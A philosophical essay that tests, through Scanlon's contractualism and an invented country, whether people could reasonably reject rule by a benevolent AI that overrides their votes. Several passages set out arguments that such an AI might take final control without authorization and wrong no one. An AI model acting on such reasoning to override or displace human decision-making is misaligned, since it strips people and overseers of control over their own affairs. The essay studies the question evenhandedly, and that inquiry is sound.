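# Whether people could reasonably reject rule by a benevolent AI that overrides their collective self-determination

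## The question, a case to test it on, and the idea of reasonable rejection

Benevolent AI rule is a hypothetical form of government in which an artificial intelligence makes the final decisions on public matters, governs a people better than they would govern themselves, and overrules them when they disagree. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a human ruler of this sort wrongs anyone. Contractualism, a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed from the early 1980s onward, provides one way to make the question precise. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The question then becomes whether people could reasonably reject rule by such an AI because of the control they would lose, even though their lives would go better under it.

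The case is hard because it removes the usual objections to unelected rulers, which are that they are often cruel, serve themselves, or make mistakes that nobody can correct. In this case, the AI is neither cruel nor selfish, and it makes fewer mistakes than the people would. The remaining objection is that the people no longer make their own decisions.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill discussed the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He thought this was a pernicious mistake. For the sake of argument, he granted that such a despot would provide good laws, light taxes and honest administration, but he noted that this would require one person to follow every branch of government in every district with only twenty-four hours in a day. An AI might not have that limit. Mill's main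 objection was that people who have no say in their common affairs stop thinking about them, and that their intelligence and moral capacities both shrink.

This objection is to an effect of despotism, the decay of people's minds and characters. A benevolent AI would count that decay as a harm and try to govern in a way that prevented it. Mill would answer that it must fail, because he thought the decay was inherent in despotic government, and he may be right. But to test whether loss of control is enough of an objection apart from such effects, we have to suppose that the AI has already counted them and that people are still better off overall.

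### Which loss is at issue

AI rule here means an arrangement in which an AI's decision on public matters is final, even against a majority vote. The AI overrides people when its decision takes effect against theirs. The definition mentions majorities because an AI that always gave way when outvoted would not be a ruler, however much of the daily work of government it did. Mill made a similar point about a despot who allows a free press, leaves local affairs to local people and consults elected councils. If the majority turned against his measures, he would remain a despot unless he deferred to them, which would make him a constitutional king.

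By assumption, the AI is benevolent, meaning that it aims at the good of the governed and achieves it more reliably than they would. This is a very large assumption. A reader commenting on an essay about handing control to AI, from the research group Forethought, objected mainly that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the right aims) is difficult to achieve and to verify "robustly, forever". Anyone who proposed to build such a ruler would have to answer that objection, but it doesn't bear on the present question, which takes the AI's benevolence as known.

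Collective self-determination is a people's control over its own laws and institutions through its own decisions. People can lose it and keep their private liberties. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) separated the question "How far does government interfere with me?" from the question "Who governs me?", and observed that answering one does not settle the other. A democracy may deprive its citizens of many liberties, and a liberal-minded despot may allow his subjects a great deal of freedom. The commenter on the Forethought essay thought it plausible that people could live freer lives under a benevolent AI ruler than they do today. Even if they could, they would not govern themselves, and Berlin considered the wish to take part in the process that controls one's life perhaps as deep as the wish for a free area of action.

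Berlin also remarked that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means, which experts or machines could settle. An AI ruler would choose ends as well, because whoever has the final word on a budget or a criminal code decides which ends a country will pursue and how much of one it will give up for another.

Writers on the risks of AI usually discuss such a loss under the heading of disempowerment. One reader of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* complained that the term doesn't distinguish worse fates from a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and are generally treated well. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates different meanings of the term. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good daily lives for themselves, with food,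 shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Domination is illegitimate power over someone, and having power over people means, roughly, being able to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Bales includes "illegitimate" because some power over others disempowers nobody. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit.

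The loss that matters here is disenfranchisement within a single country. People under a benevolent AI would not be incapacitated, since they could build good lives, probably better ones than before. Nobody can say in advance whether AI rule would also be domination, because that depends on whether the AI's power is legitimate. The case also differs from Bales's, which assumes AI systems with no concern for human flourishing. He mostly leaves aside whether each form of disempowerment is bad. And because his definition of disenfranchisement concerns the whole species, a human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity, although a people under a dictator has lost its collective self-determination just as a people under an AI has.

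### Contractualism in outline

Scanlon first stated his theory in terms of a "system of rules", in *Contractualism and utilitarianism* (1982), but his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) used principles instead. Under the later formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes, an act is wrong if it goes against any set of principles for people's conduct that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The underlying idea is that morality concerns what people can justify to one another. The philosopher Joshua Cohen gives the example of lying and stealing, which are wrong because people can reasonably reject principles that permit them, and liars and thieves cannot justify their actions to others. People who follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject stand in a relation to others that Scanlon calls mutual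 recognition, which he thinks is worth having for its own sake.

Each qualifying word bears on AI rule. "Informed" excludes agreement based on false beliefs about consequences, even understandable ones. Likewise, an objector cannot refuse AI rule because they mistakenly believe it would make the country poorer. "Unforced" excludes coercion and also the pressure a stronger party can apply by holding out for better terms. So even if people could not stop a powerful AI, that would not count in favor of accepting its rule. "Reasonably" refers to the aim of finding principles that everyone who shares that aim could agree on. Given this aim, Scanlon wrote, it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens oneself when every alternative would put much greater burdens on others.

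Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they would accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. It is not unreasonable for them to accept severe hardships for the good of all, but someone else in their position could reasonably refuse. So AI rule does not pass the test merely because many citizens would welcome it. Scanlon also held that a justification can be adequate even if others in fact refuse it, so a crowd that demands the AI's removal may or may not have grounds for reasonable rejection.

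To find out, one compares objections. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, explains how. One imagines the lives that people would lead if everyone adopted a given principle, and looks at the different positions, or standpoints, that they would occupy: under AI rule, for instance, that of the person whom the AI overrules and that of the person whom it protects. Someone in a standpoint may have a complaint, an objection based on what the principle would mean for that person. The complaints that count draw on reasons that people have in virtue of their situation, whatever their particular tastes. Rejection is reasonable when its grounds are at least as strong as anyone's objections to the alternatives, and a single acceptable alternative is enough. (Suikkanen's own wording is slightly stricter, since he requires an alternative to which nobody has an equally serious objection. The difference shows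 only when complaints tie.)

Each complaint belongs to one person, and contractualists do not add complaints together. Utilitarians do add up gains and losses, because they think the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. Suikkanen retells an example of Scanlon's in which equipment in a transmitter room falls on a man called Jones during a World Cup final and gives him extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and millions of people are watching. A utilitarian would add up the viewers' losses and let the broadcast continue, whereas a contractualist would compare Jones's pain with the loss to any one viewer and stop it. Under the same restriction, defenders of AI rule cannot appeal to the sum of millions of small gains in income, and opponents cannot appeal to the sum of millions of lost votes.

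Being the worst off under a principle is not enough reason to reject it. In his 1982 essay, Scanlon argued that the strength of that person's complaint depends on how bad their position is in absolute terms, how much better it would be under the alternative, and how much the alternative would burden somebody else. He also explained why he would not simply ask which arrangement a self-interested person would choose given an equal chance of being anyone. Such a person would choose the arrangement with the highest average, which may still be terrible for a few people.

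For a utilitarian, the AI should rule if people fare better under it, all things counted. For a contractualist, according to Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, the basic issue is how people's interests give them grounds for accepting or rejecting principles, not the value of outcomes as such. Those grounds need not concern welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that allocates benefits and burdens by race with one that allocates the same benefits and burdens at random. A person can reject the racist principle because the way it distributes them is disrespectful. Loss of control might likewise be a ground for rejection that no gain in welfare cancels. Whether it is depends on why people have reason to want outcomes to depend on their own choices.

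### A test case in three versions

In an invented country of ten million people, citizens keep their private liberties. They choose their own work, partners and religion, and they may say what they like about how the country is run. An AI has the final word on law, the budget and public health. People can debate and vote on these matters, and the AI may often follow the vote, but it overrides any vote it judges mistaken, and no vote can remove it. The AI is benevolent, and everybody knows this.

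The principle under test permits an AI, and those who install and maintain it, to override a people's decisions in this way. Scanlon's theory extends to such arrangements because people want to be able to justify their institutions, as well as their actions, to others. The case also assumes that the AI has no complaint of its own. According to Scanlon's 1982 essay, a being can have a complaint only if things can go better or worse for it, in a way comparable with human good, and it has a point of view on the world. An AI that met those conditions would raise further questions.

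The country's gains differ from one version to the next. The first row of the table shows how the country would fare without any AI.

| Arrangement | Who has the final word | Incomes | Preventable deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government without the AI | The people | Unchanged | 40,000 |
| Prosperity version | The AI | 20% higher for everyone | 40,000 |
| Lives version | The AI | Unchanged | 10,000 |
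| Advice version | The people, after hearing the AI | Unchanged | 16,000 |

In the prosperity version, nobody's life is at stake, and everyone who objects to AI rule also gains from it. The lives version adds people with much more at stake, the 30,000 a year who would die under self-government but survive under the AI. AI rule lowers a citizen's average yearly risk of a preventable death from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

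In the advice version, the AI has no power to decide anything. People listen to it, argue, and adopt enough of its advice to prevent 24,000 of those 30,000 deaths. The other 6,000 deaths a year result from leaving the decision with them. This version also affects how we should judge the lives version, because a person who rejects AI rule needs an alternative, and one that forgoes 6,000 lives a year is far easier to defend than one that forgoes 30,000.

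### Two answers

Some would say that losing control is reason enough to reject AI rule. On this view, a person could reasonably reject it in both the prosperity version and the lives version, even if the benefits were larger. The idea has a long history. Berlin quotes Kant as calling paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good, "the greatest despotism imaginable". The charge of paternalism fits the prosperity version better, because in the lives version the AI overrules some people partly to keep others alive.

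The rival answer is that loss of control is not enough to make rejection reasonable once outcomes are good enough. Someone who holds this view can admit that the loss is a real complaint, and even that it is sufficient grounds to reject AI rule in the prosperity version. They claim only that, at some level of benefit, another person's complaint against self-government becomes stronger. Arguments for handing political decisions to AI tend toward this view. Slater, in *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, points out that if the aim is to promote good governance and responsiveness to public opinion, AI might do so better than legislatures chosen by lot, which are themselves a proposed improvement on elections.

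The contractualist test compares complaints, so a serious complaint can still lose to a stronger one. Loss of control is a sufficient ground for rejecting the AI's rule if an objector who doesn't cite cruelty, error or poverty still has a complaint at least as strong as any on the other side. That complaint must match the complaint of someone who would miss out on a 20% rise in income in the prosperity version, and of someone who would die without the AI's rule in the lives version.

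## Whose reasons count, and how strong they are taken to be

Contractualists judge an act by the principles that would permit it, so the test needs a principle that would permit AI rule. It can be put this way: *whoever can govern a people better than it governs itself may take final control without its authorization.*

The principle uses the word "whoever" because Scanlon thinks of principles as general. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), a paper for a colloquium at New York University, he treats a principle as a claim about which facts are enough to justify an action, no matter who performs it. If better government is reason enough for an AI to take final control, it is also reason enough for a foreign power or a committee of economists, provided they really would govern better. The words "without its authorization" exclude the case of a people that votes an AI into power, because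 such a people has used its control to give that control up.

A general principle also gives people more to object to than a single takeover does. In Scanlon's example of privacy, people want others to stay out of their homes, and they also want to be confident that others will. They can have that confidence only if others generally accept a principle against coming in. Mill called this kind of assurance security and thought it especially important. Under the principle above, even a country that nobody has taken over lacks security, because its people have the final say only until a better governor appears.

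### The test step by step

The table applies the procedure from chapter 5 of *What We Owe to Each Other* to the invented country. It lists standpoints people would occupy under the principle or under a ban on such takeovers, and the reason a person in each would have for objecting.

| Standpoint | Reason to object | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen whom the AI overrules | The country's laws no longer depend on its citizens' decisions | Permitting AI rule |
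| Citizen of a country not yet taken over | No assurance of keeping control | Permitting AI rule |
| Citizen in the prosperity version | Goes without a 20% higher income | Forbidding AI rule |
| Citizen in the lives version whom only the AI would save | Dies | Forbidding AI rule |
| Person who would install the AI | Must hold back from doing so | Forbidding AI rule |

The complaint in the last row is weak, because a ban requires only that the would-be installers leave things alone. They may be distressed by the deaths they could have prevented, but the people who die have the strong complaint about those deaths.

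Scanlon calls reasons that depend on people's situation, and not on their particular tastes, generic reasons. He argues that someone assessing a principle can't rely on individuals' particular aims and preferences, because they can't know which individuals it will affect or how. A reason can be generic even if only a few of the people in a situation have grounds to complain.

The last step is to compare the strongest complaint against permitting AI rule with the strongest complaint against forbidding it, which is about lost income in the prosperity version and about death in the lives version. (Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to count only the single strongest reason on the other side, because an objector has to take account of everybody's.)

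In his 2025 paper, Scanlon uses the fact that one person can occupy several standpoints. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Parfit thought that on Scanlon's theory White could reject any principle that let Grey keep the organ. Scanlon answers that Parfit looked at one transfer and ignored what it would be like to live under a principle requiring such transfers. Everyone would be a possible donor as well as a possible recipient. White could keep the organ only until someone else would benefit from it more, so the power to demand organs is less valuable than it seems.

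That argument doesn't help opponents of AI rule much. If a people's AI were later replaced by an even better governor, incomes would rise further or more people would survive, so those who wanted the benefits would have nothing to regret. A second part of Scanlon's answer is more useful to them. He says that even if a person, thinking only of himself, has sufficient reason to give up secure possession of his organs in return for the power to demand one, it doesn't follow that he may impose this exchange on everyone. Others may have sufficient reason to make the opposite choice, and they have reason to want to choose for themselves. Similarly, even if one citizen could sensibly exchange political control for the AI's protection, it doesn't follow that everyone else must. The parallel is imperfect because people can decide separately about their own organs but can't each have their own criminal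 code.

A principle could also permit some beneficial takeovers and forbid others. Scanlon says that principles are often only schemas, which hold unless there are strong enough opposing reasons of a certain kind, and that deciding when those reasons are strong enough takes judgment. For example, if promises were binding no matter what, someone who desperately needed the promiser's help could reasonably object. But if a promise lapsed whenever breaking it would do somebody else more good than keeping it, promises would give no assurance, and people who want to rely on them could object. The resulting principle is that promises bind except in cases of serious need, though nobody can say in advance exactly how serious the need must be.

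A principle about self-government could take the same form. Someone whom only a takeover could save has a strong objection to an absolute ban on takeovers. But if anyone who would govern better may take over, a people gets to decide only when nobody else could decide better, which is hardly a power to decide. A middle principle would protect self-government except where the need was grave. It would still leave open whether the need to raise incomes by 20% or to prevent 30,000 deaths a year is grave enough. The analogy also assumes that people have about as much reason to want control over their laws as to want promises they can rely on.

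### Two citizens with opposite tastes

Vera and Tomas are citizens of the invented country. Vera is a nurse who finds politics tedious, votes when her sister reminds her to, and would be relieved to leave it all to the AI. Tomas has gone to party meetings every week for thirty years and would hate being ruled by an AI however well it ruled. If the test took their preferences as they are, Vera would have no complaint about losing control and Tomas would have a very strong one.

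Scanlon discusses the philosopher Gerald Gaus's view that a principle for some area of life is justified only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no principle there at all. Citizens judge this by their own standards, which need only be intelligible to others. Scanlon points out that one person who thinks certain others undeserving can then defeat a requirement to help them. On Gaus's view, Tomas could defeat a requirement to accept AI rule, for everyone, if his own standards gave no weight to the people it would save. Scanlon asks what has become of respect for such people. On Scanlon's own theory, Tomas has to take their reasons into account, and his objection may fail because of them.

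Vera's contentment doesn't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an act of cruelty can be wrong even if nobody objects to it. So if people could reasonably reject AI rule, it wrongs Vera too, even if she never minds.

Scanlon had discussed differences like this in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave at Oxford in 1986, using the example of seat belts. Some people feel that a fine for not wearing one, or even a brief warning buzzer, takes something important from them. Others, including Scanlon, regard the loss as trivial. He distinguished two things that "the value of a choice" might mean in such disagreements.

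One is the choice's fully individualized value, meaning its value to a particular person. This depends on how much the person cares about having the options and about which one comes about, how much they want to make the choice themselves, and how well they would choose. It is the value they should assign to the choice beforehand, given their own values and habits, and they may misjudge it. If Vera has firm convictions about how hospitals should treat the dying, and the AI would override them, having a say is worth more to her than she thinks. If the policies Tomas campaigns for usually turn out badly by his own standards, having a say is worth less to him than he thinks. It is still probably worth much more to him than to her.

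The other is the normalized value, which Scanlon described as "a rough assignment of values to categories of choice" that makes a fair starting point for justification. He thought moral argument normally uses this one because people assessing a principle or an institution don't know the individualized values. They also assume normal levels of foresight and self-control. On this measure, Vera and Tomas have the same complaint against AI rule, even though she is indifferent to it and he is horrified by it.

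It is hard to say how strong the complaint is, and Scanlon's own examples could support either side. He assumed that it is very important for people to choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important for them to choose how other people dress, eat and live. A vote on a criminal code is a share in a decision about the voter's own life and everyone else's. Opponents of AI rule will stress that the vote affects the voter's own life, while defenders will stress that most of the lives it affects are other people's.

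Scanlon said that letting people decide for themselves how much control to have is at best a partial solution, because people differ in how much they value having a choice, and in how much they value choosing whether to have it. On public matters, Vera and Tomas also live under the same laws, so they can't each choose a different amount of control. Scanlon called the justification of normalized values a difficult problem and said he would not try to solve it in general. So Vera can fairly ask why a complaint she doesn't feel should count as hers.

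### Why a reason that only some people feel can protect everyone

*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020), an article in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, offers an answer. It starts from Scanlon's example of a mother who promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it but says nothing, to spare her mother's feelings. According to Scanlon, promises bind because the people who receive them have reason to want assurance, but this daughter has no use for it. Concluding that the promise still binds because most people want assurance seems a bad inference, like concluding that every day in Philadelphia is sunny because most days are.

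Scanlon accepted that if the mother learned that her daughter was not interested in the machine, the daughter could not insist on it. *Generic Moral Grounding* disagrees, arguing that only the daughter can release her mother from the promise. A neighbor who told the mother that her daughter didn't want the machine might be wrong, or the daughter might have changed her mind or have some other reason for wanting her mother to keep the promise.

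The article rejects one defense of generic reasons, which is that people can't find out what everybody wants and need principles simple enough to follow. It grants that people need guidance, but argues that ignorance only excuses them when they get a case wrong and doesn't make the generic answer right. This matters for AI rule because an AI might be able to find out how much each citizen cares about self-government. If ignorance were the only reason for using normalized values, an AI that knew everyone's individualized values could set the normalized ones aside and discount Vera's complaint almost to nothing.

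The article also considers whether generic reasons are fairer to the person who has to act, since investigating each case is a burden. It objects that this would bind the mother for the sake of her own interest in fairness, when she may want to be free of the promise.

Its own solution depends on the difference between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it. A student has an interest in a campus swimming pool if swimming would be good for her health. She takes an interest in it if she cares about it, and so hopes for a pool, is disappointed that there isn't one, or lobbies for one. Nobody can care about everything worth caring about, and deciding what to care about is one way people shape their lives. On this account, a person has a generic interest in something when it would be reasonable, and reasonably foreseeable, for them to take an interest in it. This is an interest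 in being able to care about the thing, and so an interest in autonomy. The daughter has this interest even though she doesn't want the machine, so a principle that protects people who receive promises can protect her too.

The same reasoning would give Vera a complaint even while she ignores politics, because AI rule removes her chance to take an effective interest later. Next year, a new law might change how her ward is run. Under self-government, she could then campaign, vote and help decide. She could still campaign and vote under AI rule, but the AI would override any decision it judged mistaken.

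Defenders of AI rule can reply that it must be reasonable for people to take this interest, and that showing they ordinarily do isn't enough. In the article's example, people ordinarily have an interest in being esteemed by their neighbors, but actively pursuing that esteem is arguably too self-absorbed to be reasonable. Defenders could say the same of wanting the final word when someone else would use it better.

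The article also holds that a legitimate interest in control always depends on some further interest, and that wanting control for its own sake can look like "a peculiar fetish". This is a serious problem for someone who objects only to losing control. They have to explain what the control is for, and it can't be for better results, because the AI is assumed to produce those. They might appeal to vulnerability instead. The article suggests that someone who receives a promise may want control over it because she is vulnerable to the person who made it, and citizens are also vulnerable to an AI that governs them. But it adds that the importance of this kind of reason still has to be shown.

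The article leaves open how far to generalize. It calls this a moral question that may have different answers in different areas of life, depending on how much autonomy matters in each. It suggests that generic interests carry weight in promising, privacy and ownership, but probably not in fiduciary relations, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary, which exist to protect vulnerable people rather than to expand their autonomy. Vera's complaint will therefore carry little weight for someone who thinks of government as a trust held for the citizens' benefit, and much more for someone who thinks of it as the citizens managing their own affairs together. Two of the article's examples support the second view. In one, a man crosses a lawn at three in the morning in soft shoes, damaging nothing and waking nobody. In the other, a stranger secretly reads a teenager's diary that contains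 only notes on the weather. Both seem to wrong somebody without doing any harm. If they do, AI rule could also wrong people even if it makes everyone richer.

### Complaints people make on their own behalf

Scanlon also limits which reasons count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people must object on their own behalf. A group has no complaint beyond those of its members, and nobody may reject a principle on the impersonal ground that it would make the world worse. Parfit urged Scanlon to give up both limits. Scanlon still counts only personal reasons, which he describes in the 2025 paper as reasons people have because of how living under a principle would affect their lives.

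Because only individuals' own reasons count, opponents of AI rule can't rest their case on the claim that the people is sovereign and the AI would usurp its place. A people is not an additional person with a life of its own, and Scanlon, discussing Mill, doubts that "the aggregate of all persons" has a good at all. Opponents have to argue from what particular people, such as Vera or Tomas, would lose. They also can't appeal to the idea that a world of self-governing nations is finer than one without them. Likewise, defenders can't argue that civilization would reach greater heights under an AI, only that particular people would be richer or live longer.

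Allan Gibbard, another moral philosopher, questioned whether Scanlon's theory provides any basis for this limit. In *Reasons to Reject Allowing* (2003), he imagined someone who rejects any moral code that allows bear-baiting. The rejection seems reasonable, but the person makes it on behalf of the bears. Scanlon excludes it because bear-baiting isn't a matter of what people owe to one another. Gibbard replied that the theory was supposed to work out what people owe to one another, so it assumes the limit rather than deriving it. The same difficulty would arise if a citizen rejected AI rule on behalf of the dead who had fought for the country's constitution.

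In the 2025 paper, Scanlon more or less accepts that he has built the limit in. He says that the requirements to consider everyone's personal reasons and to treat similar reasons as equally important can plausibly be called moral conditions. He defends them on the ground that they make it possible to tell someone who complains that the justification took their reasons as seriously as anyone else's. A government that let people die for the sake of a splendid constitution could not tell those people this.

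Scanlon also doesn't claim that only personal reasons matter. In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), a collection of his papers, he writes that people use the word "morality" for several distinct values and that his theory covers only one of them. The end of self-government may be regrettable in a way that isn't a loss to anyone in particular, but that would not show that the AI had wronged anybody.

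### Whether "reasonable" already contains the verdict

Some critics suspect that the test is circular, because people may find a rejection reasonable only when they already think the principle permits something wrong. In Gibbard's example, settlers divide new land fairly for ranching, and later someone finds oil under a few of the ranches. The lucky ranchers say that the oil goes with the land. The others say that nobody was thinking of oil when they divided the land, so everyone should share it. Each side could reasonably reject the other's principle if it gave them less than their due, but they disagree about what each side is due.

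Today's constitutions divided up political power before anybody had a machine that could govern better than people do. In the dispute over AI rule, one side says the final word still belongs to the citizens, while the other says they received it only because there was no better alternative. If "reasonable" means "in accordance with what people are entitled to", the test of reasonable rejection won't help settle which side is right, because the two sides disagree about what people are entitled to.

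Gibbard noticed that Scanlon seemed to use "reasonable" in two senses. In the first, a reasonable position is one that the relevant reasons support. Scanlon's test would then resemble bargaining theory, which economists use to study what each party has reason to insist on, given what the others have reason to insist on. In the second, people are unreasonable if they accommodate others less than they should, so calling them unreasonable is already a moral criticism.

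Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, found the same problem in Scanlon's treatment of free riding, which means breaking a rule that enough other people are keeping. Scanlon said people could reject a principle allowing free riding because free riding is unfair. But some unfairness is too minor for morality to forbid, so Adams concluded that Scanlon must be judging free riding to be unfair enough to be wrong, which is what he was supposed to show. Adams added that this circularity would not be a serious problem if Scanlon were offering only a criterion for telling right from wrong, but that it matters because Scanlon also wants to explain what wrongness is.

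A criterion is enough to decide whether AI rule would wrong people, but it must be able to correct the beliefs people already hold when they apply it. Gibbard's worry therefore remains even if Scanlon gives up the larger ambition.

Scanlon replied in 2025 by adopting the first of Gibbard's two senses. He says that what is reasonable is what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of reasons. When we call someone unreasonable for refusing to believe clear evidence, we aren't making a moral criticism. Moral content comes in only through the choice of which reasons to admit and how much importance to give them. He excludes rights from the reasons admitted, because the theory is meant to explain what it is to have a right and why it matters. So he says we can't defend Grey's keeping his organ by saying that people have a right to their organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia also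 excludes "because it is wrong", on the ground that wrongness is not something that happens to a person.

Because of these exclusions, opponents of AI rule can't begin from a right of peoples to govern themselves, and defenders can't begin from a right to the best available government. Each side instead has to say what it would be like for someone to live under the other side's principle. This rules out many tempting arguments and makes it easier to see where someone is assuming the conclusion.

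This doesn't settle how much the remaining complaints weigh. Scanlon concedes that once security counts, judgments about which reasons are sufficient become complicated, and may be less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain. Most people are more certain that Grey may keep his organ than about any balance of reasons for and against. Scanlon also says that whether an interest is relevant to a decision is, broadly speaking, a moral question. In *Morality and Responsibility*, he says he is still struggling with how much moral content judgments of sufficient reason already have.

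In Grey's case, people have a firm conviction to check their reasoning against, but they share no conviction about benevolent AI rule. People who start out thinking self-government is sacred will probably find its loss a strong complaint, while those who start out thinking it is a means to good policy will probably find it a weak one, and the procedure can't show that either group is mistaken.

### More than one acceptable set of principles

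Adams raised another difficulty for Scanlon's theory, which holds that an act is wrong if it is disallowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Adams argued that only a complete set of principles can disallow an act, because each principle has exceptions that the others determine. But two complete sets might both be reasonable. If adopting one means rejecting the other, then people can reasonably reject either, so no set passes the test and the theory implies that no act is wrong.

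Adams suggested avoiding this problem by saying that to reject a set of principles could mean refusing to accept it as a justification for anybody's conduct. I may live by one set and still accept that another justifies what you do. Several sets can then pass the test, and an act is wrong if all of them disallow it. Adams left open whether there would be enough such acts.

Allowing more than one acceptable set of principles makes it harder to argue against AI rule. Suppose that one acceptable set protects self-government whatever the consequences, and another lets it give way when enough lives are at stake. If enough lives were at stake, the AI would do nothing wrong by taking over, because an acceptable set permits it. Opponents therefore have to show that every acceptable set forbids AI rule. Defenders take on a similar burden if they claim that a people would do wrong to keep the AI out,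 since they must then show that every acceptable set forbids keeping it out. It might turn out that the AI may take over and also that the people may keep it out.

Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices applies when several arrangements would be acceptable. Under this principle, it is wrong to violate a widely accepted practice if people need some such practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want, and if the accepted one is not unnecessarily burdensome or unfair. In the 2025 paper, Scanlon uses the principle to explain why it is wrong to break a society's conventions about privacy, even though different conventions might have worked just as well.

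A working constitution seems to be a practice of this kind, since a country needs a settled way to decide who has the final word so that its citizens don't fight over it. An AI that seized control would violate the practice, even if it would have been just as acceptable for people to set up AI rule in the first place. But the principle doesn't protect unnecessarily burdensome practices, and self-government in the lives version results in 30,000 deaths a year. Whether that burden is unnecessary depends on the alternatives, and an AI that only advised would reduce the deaths to 6,000. Opponents of AI rule also take a risk in using this argument, because once AI rule had been in place for a few generations, the AI's defenders could use it against citizens who wanted their power back.

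Scanlon allows that some moral questions may have no determinate answer, because facts about reasons may not settle every case. So there could be some rise in income, or some number of lives saved, at which it is neither true nor false that people could reasonably reject AI rule. Saying whether a 20% rise or 30,000 lives falls in that range requires knowing the normalized value of a person's share in political control, which Scanlon's procedure takes as an input.

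## Why people have reason to want outcomes to depend on their choices

The strength of a complaint about losing control depends on why people have reason to want control. Scanlon addressed this in his 1986 lectures, beginning with one person making one decision. He observed that it is often good for people if what happens depends on how they respond when they face the alternatives under the right conditions. He credited the basic idea to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart had applied it to excuses in the law, and Scanlon extended it to moral principles and political institutions.

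Scanlon distinguished three kinds of reason for wanting a choice. Instrumental value, which he also called "predictive" in his lectures, is the value of a choice as a way of getting results that suit the chooser. Representative value is the value of a result's expressing the chooser's own judgment, taste or feeling. He called it "demonstrative" in the lectures, "representative" in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other*, and "representational" in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon 2013). Symbolic value is the value of having others recognize one as competent to make the choices that they expect people to make for themselves. He never claimed that the list was complete, or that a choice could have only one kind of value.

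### Menus, presents and clothes

A diner has an instrumental reason to want to choose from the menu himself, because he wants to enjoy his food and his choice is usually a good predictor of what he will enjoy. Scanlon mentions that how good a predictor it is depends on conditions such as how much the diner knows about the cuisine, whether he is drunk, and whether he is too eager to impress his companions with his French.

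The instrumental value of choosing also depends on how reliable the other ways of deciding are. In an exotic restaurant, Scanlon may be more likely to get a meal he likes if his sophisticated friends order for him. His choice can lose its instrumental value without any change in him, because someone else at the table knows more about the food.

His example of representative value is an anniversary present for his wife. If he cared only about giving her something she would like, he would do better to let her pick it. He wants to choose it himself so that it reflects his feelings about her, his memory of what she likes, and the time and imagination he put into finding something unusual and amusing. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do these better. He wants even more strongly to choose his own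 career and way of life.

In all these cases the chooser knows that somebody else might choose better, and still has a reason to choose. But the choice has representative value only if the result shows something about the chooser. If a husband bought his wife the first thing he saw in a shop window, he would have chosen the present himself, but it would show little about what he thought of her.

Scanlon illustrates symbolic value with teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. The teenagers may have instrumental and representative reasons to object, since they know what they like and want their clothes to express it. But they may also feel humiliated, because people their age normally choose their own clothes, and a mother who doesn't allow it treats them as not yet competent. A three-year-old doesn't have this complaint, because nobody expects three-year-olds to dress themselves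 well. Symbolic value therefore depends on what a society expects of people in a given position. It can also conflict with instrumental value. In the lectures, Scanlon says he might order his own dinner, even if it turned out worse, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures.

### Choices that people are better off without

Having a choice can also be bad. If the menu is in Chinese and the diner can't read it, he may do better to let someone else order. If he regularly makes bad choices of a certain kind when drunk, he may be better off not having those choices while drunk.

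Representative value can also be negative. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Scanlon says it would have been better for her if her captor had chosen, because then nobody could have taken the result to mean that she loved one child more than the other. One child would have died either way, so having to choose was worse for her only because of what the outcome would represent. In a milder example from the lectures, a friend and a stranger have applied for the same job. Scanlon might prefer that somebody else decide, so that the appointment wouldn't have to reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty.

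People can have these reasons even if their choices have outside causes. In the lectures, Scanlon considered the Causal Thesis, his name for the view that earlier events bring about all events, including people's thoughts and decisions, according to causal laws. Even if this is true, a diner's pick from the menu still predicts what he will enjoy, whatever gave him his tastes. The choice does have to connect in the right way with what the person actually prefers and values, and stimulating someone's brain to produce a choice would break that connection.

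Manipulation can take away much of people's reason for wanting a choice, even if they formally keep it. Scanlon's examples include strict control over sources of information, a flood of one-sided information, and the use of fear to distract people from certain questions. A decision that someone makes under these conditions is a poorer guide to what will suit them and expresses less of their own judgment.

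### Four conditions for restricting people for their own good

Scanlon used these distinctions to explain why some paternalistic laws bother people so much more than others. He thought a law that restricts people's freedom for their own good is likely to seem justified under four conditions:

- People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
- Having the choice is, in the circumstances, a poor safeguard against that loss.
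- People would lose very little representative value if they could not make the choice.
- The tendency to choose wrongly is widespread, so the argument for the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior.

The condition about safeguards concerns the instrumental value of choice, and the condition about a widespread tendency protects its symbolic value. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, a law against it doesn't mark anyone as less competent than their neighbors.

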